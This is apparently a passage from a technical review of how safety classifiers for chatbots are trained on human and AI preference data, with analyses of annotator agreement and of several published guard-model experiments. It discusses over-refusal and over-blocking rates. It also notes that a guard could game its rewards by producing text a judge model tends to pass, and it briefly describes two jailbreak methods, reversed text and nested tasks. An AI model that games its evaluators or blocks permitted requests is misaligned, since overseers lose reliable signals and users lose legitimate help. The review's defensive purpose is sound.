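GPT-4 also recommended labels with a written analysis, which annotators read while forming their own judgement. In the published figures, the human groups (crowdworkers, quality inspectors, managers and researchers) agreed with one another between 83.8% and 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 82.3% to 86.2% of the time. Both ranges are probably too high as measures of independent judgement, because GPT-4's suggestions had already brought the annotators' labels closer to its own and to each other's.

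*BeaverTails* gives a less flattering picture. Its crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of safety labels, but on only 60.9% of comparisons for harmlessness and 62.4% for helpfulness. Two people tossing coins would agree on half. Suppose that every item has a right answer and each rater finds it independently with probability $a$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

The 81.7% agreement on safety labels corresponds to raters who are right about 90% of the time, and the 60.9% agreement on harmlessness comparisons corresponds to raters who are right about 73% of the time. The comparisons were therefore much noisier than the labels, even though people often recommend comparisons as the easier task.

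Part of this noise probably comes from the choice of pairs. In one example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both replies recommend deceptive emails that install malware, and annotators graded both as severe harm, but the guidelines still require annotators to choose between them unless the two texts are nearly identical. The guidelines also let annotators withdraw questions that depend on personal taste, such as creative writing, or that need expert knowledge. Annotators could have withdrawn the locksmith scene for these reasons, along with other disguised requests on which a classifier needs the most help.

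### Why comparing replies doesn't teach a guard to judge prompts

Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a dangerous question with a safe reply counts as safe. In one example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the chatbot answers that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators labelled this exchange safe, but a classifier that screens prompts should probably flag the question. A developer who applied the exchange's label to the prompt alone would train the classifier to let bribery requests through.

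A deeper problem is that the comparisons don't determine the relative scores of replies to different prompts. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so any part $c(x)$ of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, as it does in DPO. A reward model could score every reply about bribery high and every reply about baking low, and still fit all the comparisons perfectly.

A guard that screens replies can use the comparisons, but they don't set a threshold between safe and unsafe. In the database example, the reply that annotators marked as less harmful is still severely harmful. The cost model in Safe RLHF, a method from the same group for training assistants, therefore also learns from each reply's safe or unsafe label, which makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe scores.

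For a guard that screens prompts, raters would have to compare two verdicts or two explanations for the same prompt, so that they are judging outputs the guard itself might write. They could also judge which of two prompts is more dangerous. In that case $c(x)$ no longer cancels, but someone still has to set the threshold.

### When raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters: they misunderstand the task, the policy is vague, or they hold different values. The study used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. The researchers fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if the text contains X and Y", and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels.

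Some raters misread the task and flagged conversations in which the user was abusive, although their job was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy was unclear about whether that was acceptable. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks kindly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better instructions fix the first problem and a clearer policy fixes the second, but the third requires somebody to decide whose view counts. In practice the last two overlap, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

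Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how often culture decides the verdict. Out of 1,062 candidate papers and datasets, only eight recorded both the raters' countries and their demographics. The researchers sorted countries into four groups along two axes from an international survey of values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression. If $k$ of the $n$ raters in group $q$ flag an item, the probability that most people in that group would flag it is

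$$H_q=P(\theta>0.5),\qquad \theta\sim\text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)$$

An item is culturally sensitive if it is more likely than not that one particular group would flag it and no other would. All five raters from the group high on traditional and self-expression values flagged an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression group did. The values of $H$ are therefore 0.984 and 0.002. If these are the only two groups, the probability that the comment offends one and not the other is about 0.98. In a single majority vote of all thirteen raters, the comment passes by eight to five.

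Between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with the most usable items, using a probability cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduces the share to about 3% overall. Adding culture to a statistical model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average, so most of the variation is between individuals or comes from other sources.

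*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that raters agreed strongly on clearly safe or clearly harmful items but much less on a middle category called "sensitive". This is partly because items without a majority went into that category by default. Raters also agreed less about replies than about prompts.

If five of thirteen annotators flag an item, a majority vote labels it "safe", the same label it would get if none had flagged it. A guard trained with a label reward then gets no reward for detecting what offended the five. The majority is also sometimes wrong. In the *BIASX* experiment, 60.3% of the workers without explanations missed a stereotype about transgender people, so a majority vote would have labeled the post acceptable. Explanations raised the share who caught it by 18 to 20 points, enough to reverse the vote.

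The simplest alternative is to store the share of raters who flagged each message, 0.38 for the comment about the Church, and use it as the target for SFT. This records how much the raters disagreed but not who disagreed. If the developer stores each rater's label and background, the classifier can learn a separate verdict for each group. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the rules fitted to the majority's labels, so that a message is flagged if it matches any group's rules. The added rules can only increase the number of flags, so this catches more of the harm that the vote would miss but also increases over-blocking.

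### What expert labels cost

At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples to define the standard. Training expert reviewers to apply it takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues add that many labels need several rounds of correction, each taking several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

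Crowdworkers in the *BIASX* study were much faster, taking a median of 10.6 seconds per post without explanations, or about 340 posts an hour. But they were reading short posts, while Meta's reviewers may have to judge a whole account, including its posts, biography and country, against a multi-step policy. One short explanation added about four seconds per post, or 40%, and reviewers comparing explanations have to read two.

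While building *BeaverTails*, the group at Peking University found that checking labels delayed the work more than producing them, because every inspector had to stay in close contact with the researchers. Wages were not the main obstacle, as annotators earned roughly 8 to 9 dollars an hour. GPT-4 therefore did the first round of inspection for the later dataset.

An expert can label only a few hundred messages a week, so their time is better spent on messages where trained raters or models disagree than on ones everyone would label the same way. Comparisons of explanations should also focus on the disputed messages, since they take longer than labels.

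### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge costs little and can score every rollout during training. On average, it agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.71 for the judge and 0.76 among the annotators, where 1 is perfect. The check covered only 90 items, so the small gap is uncertain.

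In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched the human label on 86.4% of 7,838 texts, but most of its errors were false alarms. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. The imbalance was similar on a fresh sample of 900 texts, at 58 to 19. If this judge supplied the rewards, it would reward a guard model for the same false alarms, and reinforcement learning would make over-blocking worse while raising the average reward.

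*AltRA-Test* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It replaces one human annotation with an AI judge's and tests statistically whether the panel still agrees as well as before. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%), and in 47% when each could use its best prompt. The test is for AI judges in general, so safety judges might do better or worse. A pass also means less when the human raters hardly agree with each other, as often happens with nuanced harmful inputs.

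AI judges are weakest at standing in for people who disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) notes that they tend to agree with each other more than people do, and warns that this can hide real differences of opinion on contested subjects such as hate speech. Even so, when Oesterling and colleagues used five language models as annotators, each pair gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of items, so the choice of judge affects the training data. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict how each of four cultural groups would judge an item. On the only dataset with all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

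The models were more useful for sorting items. One small fine-tuned model separated culturally sensitive items from unanimously safe ones with an F1 of 0.72, on a test set with about equal numbers of each. This is far from reliable, but good enough to help decide which items people should see first.

### What to collect

Developers need a written policy before they collect preference data, because without one nobody can tell whether a rater has made a mistake or reads the rules differently. Written instructions also produce a usable classifier quickly. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments: labelling examples, writing rules, and instructing a language model. Instructing a model generally produced the best filters soonest,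 but those filters often stopped improving within five minutes, and some participants then pasted in examples the filter had got wrong. Participants found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. A company's policy is more formal than a personal filter, but it still seems sensible to write rules for what the developer can state and collect labels or comparisons for the rest.

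The data also needs harmless messages that closely match the harmful ones. PKU-SafeRLHF is a poor source of these for a prompt guard because most of its prompts were written under instructions to make them harmful. For the locksmith scene, a good match would keep the uncle, the nephew and the neighbour's door but ask only for their conversation while the lock opens. If raters label both versions, the guard has to learn that the usable method makes one of them harmful. The crowdworkers' mistakes on harmless look-alikes show that people need this contrast too.

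Saakyan and colleagues found that small classifiers trained to separate culturally sensitive items from safe ones generalized to plainly unsafe items, but those trained on plainly unsafe items did not generalize to sensitive ones. Developers should therefore spend most of a limited budget for human judgement on cases that divide raters, and record every rater's answer.

Finally, the test data should be labelled by different people from those who labelled the training data. If the raters who mistakenly judged whole conversations instead of replies had labelled both sets, a classifier that learned their mistake would have scored well. The same problem arises when an AI judge supplies both the rewards and the test labels, because every false alarm the classifier learned from the judge counts as correct.

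## Experiments that train on preferences

No published experiment appears to put a safety classifier through the whole RLHF sequence. In such an experiment, people would compare pairs of outputs that a guard model wrote for the same message, and their choices would determine the reward. Annotators would spend the same amount of time writing extra SFT labels for a control guard. The closest large study of reinforcement learning, by Liu and colleagues at Meta, uses label rewards and AI judges instead of human comparisons. Another group trained a classifier on human comparisons but did not apply reinforcement learning to it. Several others applied DPO or GRPO to guard models, using preferences mostly from labels or other AI models.

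### A classifier trained on human comparisons

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with two models of human preference: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model also serves as a safety classifier. It takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a cost $C(x,y)$, which is positive if the reply is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

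Crowdworkers supplied two kinds of data for it. They labelled each reply as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, and they ranked replies to the same prompt by harmlessness. Each prompt had between three and six replies, which gives between 3 and 15 pairs. In the loss below, $y_w$ is the more harmful reply of a pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a reply labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless:

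$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The term with both replies is the ranking loss of an ordinary reward model. The other two terms are logistic classification losses on the labels. Dai and colleagues justify adding them by imagining a reply with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Labeling a reply harmful then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, so every label is also a comparison.

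The human comparisons matter most when both replies have the same label. Suppose one reply is harmful, with a cost of 2, and the other is harmless, with a cost of −1. The comparison adds only 0.05 to the loss, while the labels add 0.13 and 0.31. If both replies are harmful, with costs of 2 and 1.5, the labels add 0.13 and 0.20 but the comparison adds 0.47. Training then mostly pushes the two costs apart, and the model learns degrees of harm that a yes/no label doesn't capture.

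Dai and colleagues collected data and trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. On test data, these models picked the more harmful reply 74.5%, 76.1% and 74.2% of the time, and matched the safe/unsafe label 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of the time. A single model trained on a balanced mix from all three rounds picked the more harmful reply 70.4% of the time and matched the label 85.8% of the time. Label accuracy probably fell after the first round because the data got harder, as the assistant was giving fewer harmful replies and researchers had begun writing prompts to attack it. The group reports accuracy without separating missed harm from false alarms, so the operating point is unknown.

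The ranking accuracy of 74% may be close to the limit, even though it is lower than the label accuracy. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 66.5% of harmlessness comparisons. By the same calculation as for *BeaverTails*, each rater is right about 79% of the time, so even a perfect model would match only about 79% of a rater's choices.

It would be more useful to know whether the comparisons made the cost model better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones, but testing that would take a second model trained on the labels alone and tested on the same replies. Dai and colleagues instead trained the assistant with the raw scores of a plain safety classifier in place of the cost model, and its harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less. This suggests that graded costs are a better signal for training an assistant, where it matters which of two bad replies is worse. A guard model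 only has to classify each reply as safe or unsafe, and the plain classifier could have been just as good at that.

Ji and colleagues, from the same university, trained a moderation model on the annotators' severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF, without using the comparisons. In their evaluation, it caught 94% of unsafe question-and-answer pairs with a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, while Llama Guard 2 caught 87% with a false-alarm rate of 10.7%. The new model had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same annotation scheme.

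The moderation model was less accurate at judging how severe the harm was. It correctly graded 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe ones and only 47% of minor ones. A guard model is most likely to need help with minor harm, because it is closest to acceptable speech. Adding the dataset's human comparisons to the loss, as in the cost model, might improve these grades, because the comparisons record which of two harmful replies is worse. But the moderation model was trained on labels alone, and its results show that a classifier can do well on familiar kinds of harm without preference data.

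### GuardReasoner

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guard model to write out its reasoning before judging whether a prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The SFT stage used about 127,500 examples from four public datasets. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the correct labels, so it was explaining verdicts it had been given. The examples contain about 460,000 reasoning steps, between three and four per example.

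The second stage uses DPO, and the model itself supplies the outputs for the pairs. After SFT, the team sampled several outputs for each training example at a high temperature, a setting that makes the outputs vary. If all of them were right or all were wrong, they dropped the example. If the outputs were mixed, they picked one correct output at random as the preferred one and one incorrect output as the rejected one. Each pair then got a weight:

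$$\alpha=1+\mathrm{Norm}\big(k_{\text{wrong}}-k_{\text{right}},\,\gamma\big)$$

Here $k_{\text{wrong}}$ and $k_{\text{right}}$ count the wrong and right outputs, and the normalisation scales their difference to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the weights run from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest examples count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. Most of the focus on difficult cases therefore comes from dropping the examples on which the samples agreed.

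That selection also drops the model's most confident mistakes, because they leave no correct output to prefer. To reduce this problem, the team trained three more models on different subsets of the SFT data and added the examples that those models classified correctly only some of the time. A request that one model always misclassifies can then be included if another model sometimes classifies it correctly. The enlarged sets had 23,000 pairs for the smallest model, 14,000 for the middle one and 15,000 for the largest.

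A program compared the verdict in each of these outputs with the stored label, so the preference signal is correctness. No person chose between outputs, and the only human judgments used were the labels in the public datasets. Two outputs that both reach the right verdict never form a pair, even if one is well argued and the other is absurd.

The ablation compares the SFT model with two DPO versions, one trained on pairs from its own outputs and one on the enlarged set. Each task's score is the average F1 over several benchmarks.

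| Size | Training | Prompts | Replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SFT | 78.6 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| 1B | + DPO, own pairs | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| 1B | + DPO, enlarged set | 77.2 | 79.8 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| 3B | SFT | 80.0 | 79.3 | 86.5 | 81.9 |
| 3B | + DPO, own pairs | 80.2 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 82.2 |
| 3B | + DPO, enlarged set | 80.8 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 82.6 |
| 8B | SFT | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
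| 8B | + DPO, own pairs | 80.9 | 80.4 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| 8B | + DPO, enlarged set | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

DPO on the enlarged set raised the average at every model size, but only by 0.7 to 1.0 points. SFT on the written reasoning had added roughly 4 to 8 points over models trained on labels alone. At 1B, F1 on prompts fell by 1.4 points after DPO, and the average rose because the model got better at spotting refusals, which is a different skill from spotting harm. At 3B and 8B, F1 rose by about 0.8 and 0.7 points on prompts and by 1.5 and 0.9 points on replies.

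These gains are small enough to be unreliable. The ablation reports one score per model without error bars, and its scores for the finished models differ by up to 0.7 points from those in the paper's main results. Some of the change could also come from a shift in the operating point, which F1 alone doesn't show.

The gain may also have come from extra supervised training on hard examples. During the DPO stage, the team added the SFT loss, with a weight of 2, to the preference loss to keep the model from collapsing. The final guard model therefore got more supervised training as well as DPO. The ablation has no model that got extra SFT on the same hard examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain required preferences.

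Errors in the test labels matter more than the gain from DPO. Three annotators reviewed test examples on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the stored label, and they read its verdict and explanation while doing so. After their corrections, the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. Many stored labels may well be wrong, but the procedure favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed its apparent mistakes and not the cases where it agreed with a wrong label. Its explanations may also have swayed them, since bad explanations misled moderators in the *BIASX* experiment.

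For the 8B model, the second stage took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 25.2 for SFT. The greater overhead comes in use, because the guard writes about 260 tokens per message, while a label-only version writes 17. This raises the time per message from 14 to 36 milliseconds on the team's hardware.

Later guard models vary this recipe. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) finds difficult samples through disagreement between models and trains on them with continued SFT, DPO or GRPO. *DT-Guard* (2026) samples three outputs per training example. Examples with three wrong outputs go back into SFT, where they appear more often, while examples with both right and wrong outputs go to DPO. This fits the theory well, because a guard that gives the right label a probability of 0.02 gets all three outputs wrong 94% of the time, and SFT is the method that still learns quickly from such a case. But the two stages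 train on different examples, so a gain from one can't show that its method would have beaten the other on the same data.

### Pairs that experts choose

In *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people chose between a guard model's possible outputs. The guard reads an image, a question about it, and the chatbot's written reasoning and final answer. It looks for harm that appears only in the reasoning, for example when a chatbot works out how to get past the lock on an electrical box but then advises the user to call a professional.

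Three AI models wrote an analysis and a judgement for each training example, on a scale of safe, potentially harmful and harmful. The team sorted the examples by how the three votes fell:

| Votes | Examples | Use in training | Who decides what is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4,625 | SFT | AI models |
| Two against one | 4,950 | DPO, with the majority's output preferred | AI models |
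| Three different judgements | 287 | Second round of DPO | Human experts |

For each of the 287 examples, three safety experts selected one correct output and one that was wrong in a typical way. The second round of DPO combined these pairs with 726 others, in which the guard had preferred an output that another AI model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged to be wrong. Human choices made up 28% of the pairs in that round and about 5% of all preference pairs in training.

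This seems to be the closest a guard model has come to learning from human preferences over its own kind of output, but it still falls short of comparing explanations. The three outputs for a disputed example each gave a different judgement, so an expert who picked the correct output was also picking a label, which a plain annotation form would have collected just as well.

The finished guard reached an F1 of 93.1% on the team's own test set, 13.5 points above the best earlier system. That lead reflects both new training data for a new task and three training stages, so it can't be credited to the 287 human choices. Comparing the guard before and after the last round would not isolate the experts' contribution either, because that round mixes their choices with the AI-judged pairs.

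*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for text without images. Samples on which three AI models agreed were used for SFT, and disputed ones for DPO. Human experts relabelled the samples on which all three models voted differently, which took about 3% of the effort of labelling everything by hand. As in *GuardTrace-VL*, people settled the hardest cases and AI models supplied most of the preferences.

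### A reward model that scores the rewrite

In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model with GRPO, using a reward model trained on preference data. This resembles the last steps of RLHF, but the reward model scores a different part of the output from the safety label.

The guard writes an analysis of the possible good and bad intentions behind a user's query, labels the query "completely unharmful", "borderline unharmful", "borderline harmful" or "completely harmful", and rewrites it to remove any danger. The system refuses queries labeled "completely harmful" and passes on the others, usually in their rewritten form.

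SFT used about 163,000 queries with analyses, labels and rewrites by DeepSeek-V3. The developers checked the labels against the original datasets and two existing guard models, and had DeepSeek-V3 redo the wrong ones. They then selected 24,000 queries for GRPO. About 7,000 of these had unsafe rewrites after SFT, and about 3,000 were completely harmful queries that the model had put in a milder class. The other 14,000 were harmless queries, half of which had labelling errors.

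Each output earned the sum of five rewards, each worth up to 1:

- The format reward required each section to appear once, in the right form.
- The label reward was 1 for the stored label and 0.5 for some neighbouring ones.
- The safety reward depended on whether the guard model WildGuard judged the rewritten query to be safe.
- The utility reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, the preference-trained reward model.
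- The length reward favoured short rewrites and short replies.

To compute the utility reward, the developers gave each rewritten query to a small chatbot and scored its reply with a preference model. In each group of eight outputs, the best rewrite received 1 and the worst received 0. The utility reward was always 0 for completely harmful queries. The developers used the preference model only to score how useful the rewrites were, not to check whether labels were correct.

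It could still affect the labels by accident, because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, including the tokens of the label. Suppose two outputs differ only in their labels and the usefulness of their rewrites. One has the exact label and the least useful rewrite, and earns a combined reward of 1 for them. The other has a neighbouring label and the most useful rewrite, and earns 1.5. Training then reinforces the wrong label because it came with a better rewrite.

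The half-points in the label reward also discourage refusals in doubtful cases. Calling a completely harmful query "borderline harmful" earns 0.5, but calling a borderline harmful query "completely harmful" earns nothing. If a query has a probability $\eta$ of being completely harmful and is otherwise borderline harmful, the stricter label earns $\eta$ on average and the milder one $1-\eta/2$, so the stricter label has the higher expected reward only when $\eta>2/3$. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which would weaken this effect, but the other four rewards keep the effect from cancelling exactly.

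The developers compared the guard after SFT alone with the guard after SFT and reinforcement learning. The first three measures come from six benchmarks, and the last comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards.

| Size | Stage | Harmful queries let through | Harmless queries refused | F1 | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | SFT | 6.7% | 4.1% | 92.7 | 2.8% |
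| 1.5B | SFT + GRPO | 2.6% | 1.8% | 97.0 | 3.6% |
| 3B | SFT | 5.2% | 4.4% | 93.3 | 4.6% |
| 3B | SFT + GRPO | 1.5% | 0.0% | 99.2 | 5.4% |
| 7B | SFT | 4.7% | 4.1% | 93.8 | 0.4% |
| 7B | SFT + GRPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.5% |

Both kinds of error fell on the benchmarks. Moving a threshold can't normally reduce both, but it can here because of how the queries are scored. A harmless query counts as an error only if the guard labels it completely harmful, and a harmful query can count as handled if WildGuard approves the rewrite. A guard that labelled every query "borderline harmful" and rewrote it safely could therefore score perfectly without being able to tell harmful queries from harmless ones.

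Part of the published score comes from rewriting. When the developers let the guard rewrite only the queries it had called borderline harmful, F1 for the finished 7B model fell from 99.4 to 96.7. Most of the lost points must come from harmful queries that the guard had labelled unharmful and that only the rewrite had made safe. For a guard that only gives verdicts, these count as ordinary misses. Shen and colleagues don't report the same figure for the SFT model, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from more accurate labels.

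The experiment also used WildGuard both to reward rewrites during training and to test them afterward, so reinforcement learning could raise the score by producing text that WildGuard tends to pass, whether or not it was safe.

The jailbreak test is more independent, because Llama Guard 3 judged the replies that four chatbots gave. After reinforcement learning, the attacks' average success rate rose slightly at all three model sizes. In the 3B model, the results for some individual attacks changed more than the average. After GRPO, the success rate of FlipAttack, which hides a request by reversing its text, fell from 8% to 0%. But the success rate of ReNeLLM, which wraps a harmful request inside another task, rose from 15% to 27%. These figures are rough because each attack used only 50 requests, but there is no sign in them that this mix of rewards improved the detection of disguised harm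 in general.

The second stage introduced all five rewards and the 24,000 selected queries at once, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole stage. The developers would have to train another guard with the utility reward switched off to learn what the preference-trained reward model contributed. Testing whether human preferences can improve the verdict would require a reward model that scores the verdict.

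### DPO and the balance of refusals

A study of assistants is relevant here because an assistant that refuses a prompt makes much the same decision as a guard that flags it. The share of harmful prompts the assistant refuses is like recall, and the share of harmless prompts it refuses is like the false-alarm rate. The assistant was also trained to write replies, so its results can only suggest what DPO might do to a classifier.

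In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied SFT and then DPO to models that can answer in Arabic. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written prompts. DPO used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless preference pairs. In the harmful pairs, a rule always ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. In the harmless pairs, for the version below, a helpful answer ranked above a refusal. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, identified refusals and matched human judgement on 88.7% of a sample of 300.

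The separation column is calculated from the published rates. It assumes that a model's tendency to refuse follows one bell curve for harmless prompts and another of the same width for harmful ones, and gives the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Changing only the refusal threshold does not affect this number.

| Model | Harmless refused, before and after DPO | Harmful refused, before and after DPO | Separation |
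|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% | 2.33 → 2.35 |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% | 2.21 → 2.00 |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% | 2.40 → 2.16 |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% | 2.23 → 2.26 |

DPO on the same kind of preference data made Llama refuse more and Qwen 7B, Qwen 3B and ALLaM refuse less. Llama and Qwen 7B separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before, which is what a shift of the operating point would produce. Qwen 3B and ALLaM became somewhat worse at separating them, and none of the four clearly improved. A developer would call DPO a success for Llama if they checked only harmful prompts, or for Qwen 7B if they checked only harmless ones.

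The results also depend on details of the run. With harmless pairs that ranked one helpful answer above another, one Llama run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and another refused 74.8%. The two training files listed the examples in different orders, but the software reshuffled them, so Zbib and colleagues don't attribute the gap to ordering. When they repeated their chosen SFT runs with three random seeds, refusal rates varied by about one percentage point or less. The comparison between the two DPO runs used a single seed, and a developer who trained only one of them would not have known that the other result was possible.

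## Ablations on public benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 hold the guard model fixed and add GRPO after SFT, which comes closer to isolating the second stage than most of the experiments with preference pairs. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba that is rewarded for matching stored labels. Huang and colleagues trained GuardAdvisor with an AI judge that gives a reward only when the label is right and the explanation is consistent. Neither team had people compare outputs, so both studies test reinforcement learning without human preferences.

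### Label first or explanation first

Alibaba's guard classifies a text as "safe" or as one of 28 risk categories. It outputs the category code as its first token, followed by an explanation, so an operator who needs a fast answer can read one token and stop.

For the ablation, Lin and colleagues trained one model with SFT alone and another with SFT followed by GRPO, both on the same 2 million samples. Each rollout received 0.5 for the right status (safe or unsafe) and another 0.5 for the right category, with 0.2 deducted if the format was wrong. A large language model wrote most of the labels, and a second model checked them. The reward is therefore based on agreement with largely AI-written labels, which is not human feedback even in the loose sense.

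The team then tested both models in two modes, with the label before the explanation and with the explanation before the label. The scores are F1, and the last row averages the eight above it.

| Test | Label first, SFT | Label first, + GRPO | Explanation first, SFT | Explanation first, + GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 79.75 | 78.39 | 79.84 |
| Replies | 80.63 | 80.58 | 78.34 | 80.89 |
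| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 76.46 | 74.19 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual replies | 78.51 | 78.21 | 76.42 | 78.55 |
| Attack prompts | 93.66 | 93.79 | 92.47 | 94.09 |
| Attack replies | 83.79 | 83.86 | 82.10 | 83.55 |
| Safe completion, prompts | 89.32 | 89.91 | 88.58 | 90.53 |
| Safe completion, replies | 53.87 | 54.93 | 53.17 | 54.76 |
| Average | 79.3 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 80.2 |

The attack tests use jailbreaks, and the safe completion tests check whether the guard lets constructive answers through.

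With the label first, GRPO raised the average by only 0.4 points. F1 rose by 1.2 points on ordinary prompts, did not change on replies, and fell slightly on multilingual replies. The theory predicts roughly this result when the label comes before any reasoning.

With the explanation first, GRPO raised every score by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But the SFT model had scored lower on all eight tests with the explanation first than with the label first, so part of the gain only recovers that loss. Comparing each model in its better mode (SFT with the label first, GRPO with the explanation first) leaves an average gain of 0.9 points, almost half of it from multilingual prompts.

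Lin and colleagues conclude that the SFT model's explanations don't reliably support its verdicts and may distract from them. This is plausible because the SFT they describe puts the label before the explanation, so the model learned to justify a verdict it had already given rather than to reason towards one. GRPO may have helped mostly by giving the model practice at explaining before labelling. The ablation doesn't include an SFT model trained on explanations that come first, which would show how much of the gain needs reinforcement learning. *GuardReasoner-Omni*, which rewards correct labels and short outputs, also found that GRPO improved on SFT in a reasoning guard, for both prompts and replies.

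Some of the training signal rewarded choosing the right harm category, which the benchmarks don't score. Suppose all eight rollouts flag a harmful message, but four give the stored category, "hacker attack", and four say "malicious code". The first four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.5. Standard GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the rollouts had missed the harm. This training would be useful to an operator who wants accurate categories, but it may not improve F1 on safe versus unsafe.

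The team's published examples of better reasoning are also open to question. One user asks which common household items people mistake for tools for making drugs. The SFT model treated this as a neutral question about public safety, while the GRPO model's reasoning closely associated the topic with illegal drug production. Another user asks which physical faults bring down network hubs and how an attacker could exploit them, and the GRPO model again treated the question with more suspicion. Lin and colleagues present both as better awareness of risk. That is reasonable for the network hub question, because the user asks outright how to exploit the faults. But the household question is probably harmless, and a guard model that treats a topic as suspicious because criminals are interested in it is likely to over-block.

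The released model uses SFT only. Alibaba wanted a fast verdict from the first token, because explaining first would have slowed every decision, and GRPO had added almost nothing to first-token verdicts. Leaving GRPO out also kept training simple. The released model was trained on the full dataset, and the extra supervised data seems to have helped far more than GRPO. On the same eight groups of tests, the released 8-billion-parameter model averages 86.3, compared with 79.3 for the ablation's SFT model. On safe completion replies, it scores 80.8, compared with 53.9 for the ablation's SFT model, and GRPO added only one point there. The comparison is rough because the size of the ablation's model is not reported.

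Lin and colleagues report only F1, from a single run of each model. They used fixed thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies, so some of the changes in F1 could come from a shift in the operating point. The GuardAdvisor paper reports accuracy separately for harmful and harmless inputs, so readers can check for such a shift.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed harm

Huang and colleagues tested GuardAdvisor on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless inputs. The first row below is the model after SFT, and each later row adds GRPO with different data. A "new dataset" is a set of harmless inputs from a source the model had not seen during SFT.

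| Training | Accuracy on harmless inputs | Accuracy on harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.99% | 97.78% |
| + GRPO, 1 new dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% |
| + GRPO, 7 new datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% |
| + GRPO, balanced categories as well | 95.08% | 85.95% |

The final recipe gained 26 points on harmless inputs and lost 12 on harmful ones.

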